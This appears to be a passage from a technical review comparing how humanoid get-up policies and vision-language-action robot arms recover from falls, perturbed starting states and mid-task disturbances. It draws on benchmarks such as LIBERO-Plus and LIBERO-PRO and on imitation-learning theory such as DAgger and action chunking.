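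| System | Starting postures | Policies | Result on the real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanUP (He and colleagues) | On the back or front | Two, for rolling over and getting up | 78.3% getting up, 98.3% rolling over |
| HoST (Huang and colleagues) | On the ground or a slope, against a wall, on a platform | Separate training for starts on the front | 20 of 20 |
| ReLoco (Fu and colleagues) | Wherever the robot lands after a kick | One, which also walks and runs | 34 of 34 falls, plus 8 safety stops |

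The success rates aren't directly comparable, because the robots, surfaces and starting positions differ.

Combining skills in one policy has been difficult. Huang and colleagues found that training from the back and the front together worsened performance because experience from the two positions interfered. *Unified Perceptive Fall Safety for Humanoids* (2026) notes that most earlier work also separated falling safely from standing up. Fu and colleagues reduced the interference by giving upright and fallen robots different task rewards and example motions, and by normalising the advantages separately for each group. The policy receives no signal indicating which group the robot is in.

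These policies need a lot of simulated experience. HumanUP used about 5 billion steps, at least 35 times as many as ARS needed to reach its threshold on Humanoid. *ReLoco* used about 2 billion, and made early training much faster by pulling the robot's head upward with a force of 400 N that was gradually removed. The robot no longer needed the pull after about 1,900 training iterations. In a run with no pull, its success rate did not pass 80 percent until about iteration 16,900.

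All of these systems use neural networks, and none of the comparisons varies the size of the policy. The results therefore don't show whether a linear or RBF policy could make a humanoid stand up from the ground.

### Recovery outside the training conditions

A high success rate in simulation may drop when the terrain changes. Xu and colleagues ran HoST and HumanUP in their own simulator, using the same G1 model and success criteria for both.

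| Method | Flat ground | Gravel | 15-degree slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| HoST | 92.1% | 23.5% | 52.9% |
| HumanUP | 89.9% | 61.3% | 15.2% |

HoST and HumanUP are almost equal on flat ground, but HoST is far better on the slope and HumanUP is far better on the gravel. *UniReLo* scored 97.2 percent on gravel and 89.4 percent on the slope, but it had trained on exactly these terrains, so part of its lead again comes from matching training and test conditions.

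Small errors in the simulator can matter just as much. He et al. trained one version of HumanUP with a simplified model of the robot's surface. When they tested this version in simulation with the detailed model, the robot got up from its back in 94 percent of trials. The real robot failed all five attempts on flat ground, probably because its body touched the floor in places it had not touched during training.

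*ROOF* (2026) trains the G1 to get up from under plates. The real robot stood up in every attempt on open flat ground but in only 95 of 150 attempts under obstacles. Most of these obstacles differed from the training plates in shape, weight or how they could move. The robot could push a board or box aside or roll out from under a table, but it usually failed when a ladder under a board trapped one of its limbs.

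## Off-trajectory tests of robot policies trained from demonstrations

Robot arms that pick up and place objects often learn from demonstrations instead of rewards. An expert, either a person or an existing controller, performs the task many times, and a training algorithm fits a policy to the recorded observations and actions. Behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, treats the recordings as ordinary supervised data. Most recordings show successful motions, so the training data has few examples of how to recover from a mistake.

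### How small errors compound

Suppose a cloned policy moves the gripper a centimetre too far left while reaching for a cup. Few demonstrations passed through that position, so the next action is less accurate and may take the gripper further off course. The fingers may then miss the cup when they close.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how fast such errors can add up. Let $\epsilon$ be the probability that the policy chooses a different action from the expert, averaged over the states the expert visits. If an episode has $T$ steps and each step costs between 0 and 1, the total expected cost $J$ satisfies

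$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

where $\hat\pi$ is the learned policy and $\pi^*$ the expert. The square appears because the policy has $T$ chances to make a first mistake, and each mistake can spoil up to $T$ later steps. With an error rate of 0.1 percent, the bound allows an extra cost of 10 over 100 steps and 40 over 200 steps. In some problems the cost really does grow this fast.

The usual remedy is DAgger (dataset aggregation), from Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. It collects corrections in the states that the learner itself reaches:

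1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Run the policy and record the states it visits.
3. Ask the expert which action it would have taken in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to the data, retrain on everything, and repeat from step 2.

After enough rounds, the extra loss is at most about $uT\epsilon_N$, where $\epsilon_N$ is the error of the best single policy on all the states collected, and $u$ is the most loss that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can repair any mistake within a few steps, $u$ is a small constant and the bound grows only in proportion to $T$. If one mistake can ruin the rest of the episode, $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the guarantee is no better than before. A walker that cannot get up after a fall is close to the second case. An arm that misses a cup is closer to the first, because it can usually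 try again.

### Continuous actions

The 2010 bound is based on whether each action is right or wrong. That works for video game buttons, but a learned torque almost never equals the expert's exactly, so $\epsilon$ would be close to 1 and the bound would be useless.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that imitation errors can be much worse with continuous actions than with discrete ones. They constructed systems in which deviations die out both without feedback and under the expert's control. Even in these systems, a smooth, deterministic policy trained only on the expert's recordings can make errors that exceed its training error by a factor that grows exponentially with episode length.

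The proof uses two systems, each with its own expert, and the learner can't tell from the experts' recordings which system it faces. Feedback that stabilises one system destabilises the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it wouldn't imitate the expert. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't predict that every cloned policy will fail. Exceptions include policies with more complicated randomness, demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of states, and action chunking, in which the policy outputs several actions at once and executes them without observing the new state.

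A small example shows how chunking can help. Suppose a deviation $x$ shrinks by 10 percent per step if left alone, but a cloned policy adds a wrong correction of $0.2x$. The deviation then grows by 10 percent per step, or 117-fold in 50 steps. Now let the policy plan ten actions at a time, and suppose it has learned to expect deviations to shrink by 30 percent per step. Its planned corrections shrink at the same rate, so after ten steps the deviation is

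$$(2\times 0.9^{10} - 0.7^{10})\,x = 0.67\,x$$

After five such chunks, 13 percent of it remains. The policy is as inaccurate as before, but it reacts to its own errors less often, so they have time to decay.

Action chunking works only if the robot is stable without the policy's feedback. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, point out that many robot arms meet this condition because the policy sets a target position for the gripper and a low-level controller tracks it. On a simulated tool-hanging task, executing slightly longer chunks greatly improved the success rate, while predicting more actions without executing them made less difference. On HalfCheetah, where the policy sets torques directly, chunking severely hurt performance.

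For unstable robots, Zhang and colleagues instead disturb the expert's actions during some of the demonstrations and record the action the expert intended, so the data include the expert's corrections of small errors. On HalfCheetah this worked about as well as DAgger and did not require running the learned policy to collect data. Disturbances of about 0.4 per motor, on a scale from −1 to 1, still improved the result. At that noise level, recording the disturbed action instead of the intended one ruined the policy.

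### Vision-language-action models and LIBERO

A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a policy that maps camera images and a written instruction to robot motions. Developers usually start with a network trained on images and text, then train it on robot demonstrations. OpenVLA, a widely used example, has about 7 billion parameters, some 65 million times as many as the linear HalfCheetah policy, and was trained on more than 970,000 recorded robot trajectories. It divides each component of the action into 256 intervals and predicts an interval for each component, much as a language model predicts the next word.

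Researchers often compare these models on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as picking up a bowl and placing it on a plate. The standard evaluation has 40 tasks in four suites (Spatial, Object, Goal and Long). The score is the percentage of episodes in which the robot completes the task, and several models score above 95 percent.

*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the test tasks use the same instructions, objects and scenes as the training tasks. Only the objects' starting positions differ, by amounts too small to see. A high score therefore mostly measures what Witty and colleagues called repetition.

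### Changing where the robot starts

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, changed seven features of the tasks one at a time. They varied the robot's starting pose by changing the arm's joint angles by 0.1 to 0.5 (6 to 29 degrees if the unit is radians). The arm can reach such poses through its own movement, so they are off-trajectory states in the same sense as a walker's leaning pose. The table gives success rates in percent for six of the ten models.

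| Model | Standard | Changed robot start | Changed camera | Changed object layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 4.1 | 1.1 | 31.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 37.2 | 59.7 | 77.1 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 6.6 | 15.8 | 70.4 |
| π0-fast | 85.5 | 24.8 | 66.4 | 70.3 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 50.3 | 4.3 | 34.3 |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5 | 36.7 | 58.3 | 76.5 |

A policy's score on the standard tasks does not reliably predict its scores under changed conditions. π0 and UniVLA differ by one point on the standard tasks but by 44 points when the arm starts in a different pose.

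Fei and colleagues then trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 additional successful trajectories, which varied the camera, lighting, background, instructions, image noise and distracting objects, but not the robot's starting pose. Success rose from 55.6 to 92.8 percent in tests with a changed camera, but only from 21.7 to 30.3 percent in tests with a changed starting pose. As in locomotion, varied training helped most with the kinds of change it included.

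These last figures come from the final benchmark of 10,030 tasks, which excludes tasks that all or most of the tested models had solved. The benchmark is therefore harder than a random sample of the same changes.

Newer models do better. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports a model that, with no training beyond standard LIBERO, scores 96.75 percent on standard LIBERO, 80.03 percent on LIBERO-Plus overall and 60.77 percent when the robot's starting position is changed. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) reports 66.0 percent with changed starting positions for a policy that expresses motions in a local frame chosen from the observation. In a fixed frame, the same intended movement can require very different action values when the arm starts in a different position.

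*ΔWAM* (2026), a policy built around a model that predicts what will happen next, completes 96.2 percent of tasks when the robot's starting state is changed. Nearly all of these starts are therefore recoverable, so earlier models scored low because of their policies rather than the arm's physical limits. *ΔWAM* completes only 58.4 percent of tasks when the object layout is changed.

Moving the camera tests a policy differently, because the robot and the objects can be exactly where they were in training. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a model that ranks fourth of fourteen overall on LIBERO-Plus but scores only 9.8 percent when the camera moves.

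### Moving the objects

In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou and colleagues moved the objects, and the success rates of OpenVLA and π0 fell from above 90 percent to zero. π0.5, a newer model trained on more diverse data, still succeeded in 38 percent of episodes on the Goal suite, which contradicts the paper's broader statement that performance collapses to 0.0 percent.

Success depends on the size of the displacement. In a test with gradually larger displacements, OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded beyond 0.2 simulator units, while π0.5 still succeeded sometimes up to about 0.4. The layout changes in LIBERO-Plus reduced most models' success less, partly because some of those changes only added distracting objects. For several models, including π0, distractors had little effect, and moving the target caused most of the drop in success.

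In videos of the failures, the arm often reached for the place where the object had been during training, which suggests that the policy had learned to reach for a fixed location. When Zhou and colleagues removed the object, the arm still closed its gripper there, and when they replaced the instruction with random letters, it made nearly the same motion. If an object always sits in the same place in the demonstrations, a policy that reaches for that place fits the data as well as one that locates the object. The walker's data were ambiguous in the same way, because its hip angle was always twice its torso tilt.

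### Disturbing the arm in the middle of a task

The tests so far change the scene before the robot moves. In June 2026, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Back to the Familiar Future*, published a test closer to pushing a walker. They ran a policy on a standard LIBERO task, disturbed it once, and recorded whether it still completed the task. They used three disturbances:

- They offset the gripper horizontally by 4 to 10 cm.
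- They shifted the target object, or the object it had to go to, by 1 to 6 cm.
- They tipped an object over by 70 to 100 degrees.

The disturbances came close to the grasp, on average 3.3 time steps before it. Shin and colleagues excluded cases that would make the task impossible, such as an object leaving the workspace. They tested each method on the same 480 disturbed episodes, 120 per suite, with equal numbers of each type of disturbance.

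Shin and colleagues tried to improve UD-VLA, a policy that predicts an image of the near future together with its next actions. Their recovery method, B2FF, leaves the policy's weights unchanged. Before the robot moves, UD-VLA generates a series of 12 images showing how the task should unfold. After a disturbance, a small separate network picks one of up to five of these images, from slightly earlier or later in the task, and the policy then acts to reach the scene in that image. To train this network, the researchers tried each candidate image after 400 other disturbances and recorded which ones led to success.

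The table compares B2FF with its base policy, DCDP with DP, the diffusion policy to which it adds corrections, and SPR-VLA with MolmoAct, to which it adds the ability to return to an earlier stage of the task.

| Method | Standard LIBERO | After a disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| DP | 73.3% | 26.9% |
| DCDP | 74.7% | 28.1% |
| MolmoAct | 86.8% | 48.3% |
| SPR-VLA | 91.8% | 50.6% |
| UD-VLA | 91.3% | 56.3% |
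| UD-VLA with B2FF, told when to recover | 93.7% | 74.0% |
| UD-VLA with B2FF, using its own detector | 92.0% | 64.4% |

A single disturbance reduced UD-VLA's success rate by 35 percentage points. B2FF recovered about half of that loss, but only when the experimenters gave it the time of the disturbance. When it had to detect the disturbance from the robot's own motion, the gain fell from 17.7 points to 8.1. On the Goal suite, starting the recovery 10 steps late reduced success from 73.3 to 65.8 percent, and starting 40 steps late reduced it to 58.3 percent, the same as with no recovery method. The 93.7 percent success rate on standard LIBERO also depended on human input, because a person marked when each failing episode first went wrong.

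The gain depended strongly on what had moved. Averaging the published results over the four suites gives:

| Disturbance | UD-VLA | With B2FF, told when to recover | With the best available image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper offset | 55.6% | 85.6% | 91.3% |
| Object shift | 57.5% | 73.8% | 78.1% |
| Object tipped over | 55.6% | 62.5% | 71.9% |

The images of the future were generated before anything went wrong. They remain a good guide when only the gripper has moved, but when an object has tipped over, they probably show it still standing. On the Spatial suite, the success rate after tipping was slightly lower with B2FF, at 40.0 percent compared with 47.5 percent without it, a difference of only three episodes in 40.

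On a real UR5 arm, B2FF completed the task in 55 of 90 trials with a shifted gripper or object. Before the image-picking network was tuned on real failures, the success count was 50 of 90. Generating the images took about 190 seconds before the robot could start, and each recovery step needed about 2 seconds of computation.

### Arms and walkers compared

In both fields, a policy tested from a narrow set of starting states can score well even if it recovers poorly. A Hopper return or LIBERO score therefore does not show whether a policy corrects errors or rarely encounters them.

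Arms, however, have more time than walkers to correct an error. An arm with a misplaced gripper can stop for 2 seconds while a large network computes its next move. The SAC humanoids that failed after taking over another policy's gait lasted about 0.9 seconds. Walking policies therefore have to react at once, whereas for an arm, detecting the error may be the harder part.

Differences between the policies also make direct comparison unreliable. VLA models have billions of parameters, learn from demonstrations and have to find objects in images. When one fails after an object moves, it may have failed to detect the new position, or it may have detected it but lacked a suitable motion. A linear walking policy receives the robot's posture as numbers, so its failures after a push can't come from misreading an image. The manipulation results support the general warning about narrow tests, but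 they are weak evidence of how large a push a linear or RBF policy can withstand.

### Reinforcement learning after imitation

Reinforcement learning could in principle supply what demonstrations lack, because the policy then trains in states that its own mistakes produce. One model in the *LIBERO-Plus* comparison, RIPT-VLA, is OpenVLA-OFT trained further with a policy-gradient method whose reward depends only on whether the task succeeds. The extra training did not improve success from changed robot starting states (36.7 percent, against 37.2 for OpenVLA-OFT) or with changed layouts (76.5 percent against 77.1).

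Shin and colleagues trained UD-VLA itself on recovery attempts, using the same number as for B2FF. The table gives success rates on the Object suite.

| Training | Standard | After a disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| None (original UD-VLA) | 93.2% | 52.5% |
| Imitating successful recoveries | 73.0% | 34.2% |
| Reward-based imitation | 66.0% | 25.0% |
| Learning from preferences between attempts | 79.0% | 48.3% |

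All three kinds of training lowered success both after a disturbance and on the standard tasks. But they used few attempts, so they are weak evidence about reinforcement learning with extensive practice. Reinforcement learning seemed to help the much smaller network that picks B2FF's images. Success after a disturbance rose from 65.0 to 69.2 percent when a reward-based stage followed supervised training, but the gain was only five successes in 120 episodes.

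The locomotion results suggest that reinforcement learning might still help. Humanoids learned to get up when training repeatedly started them on the ground, often with an upward pull or a detailed reward to make early progress possible. RIPT-VLA's training has neither aid, and it discards any starting situation in which all the policy's attempts succeed or all fail. If a displaced gripper makes the policy fail every time, the policy learns nothing from practising in that position. Training would have to begin with displacements small enough for the policy to succeed occasionally, then increase them as it improves.
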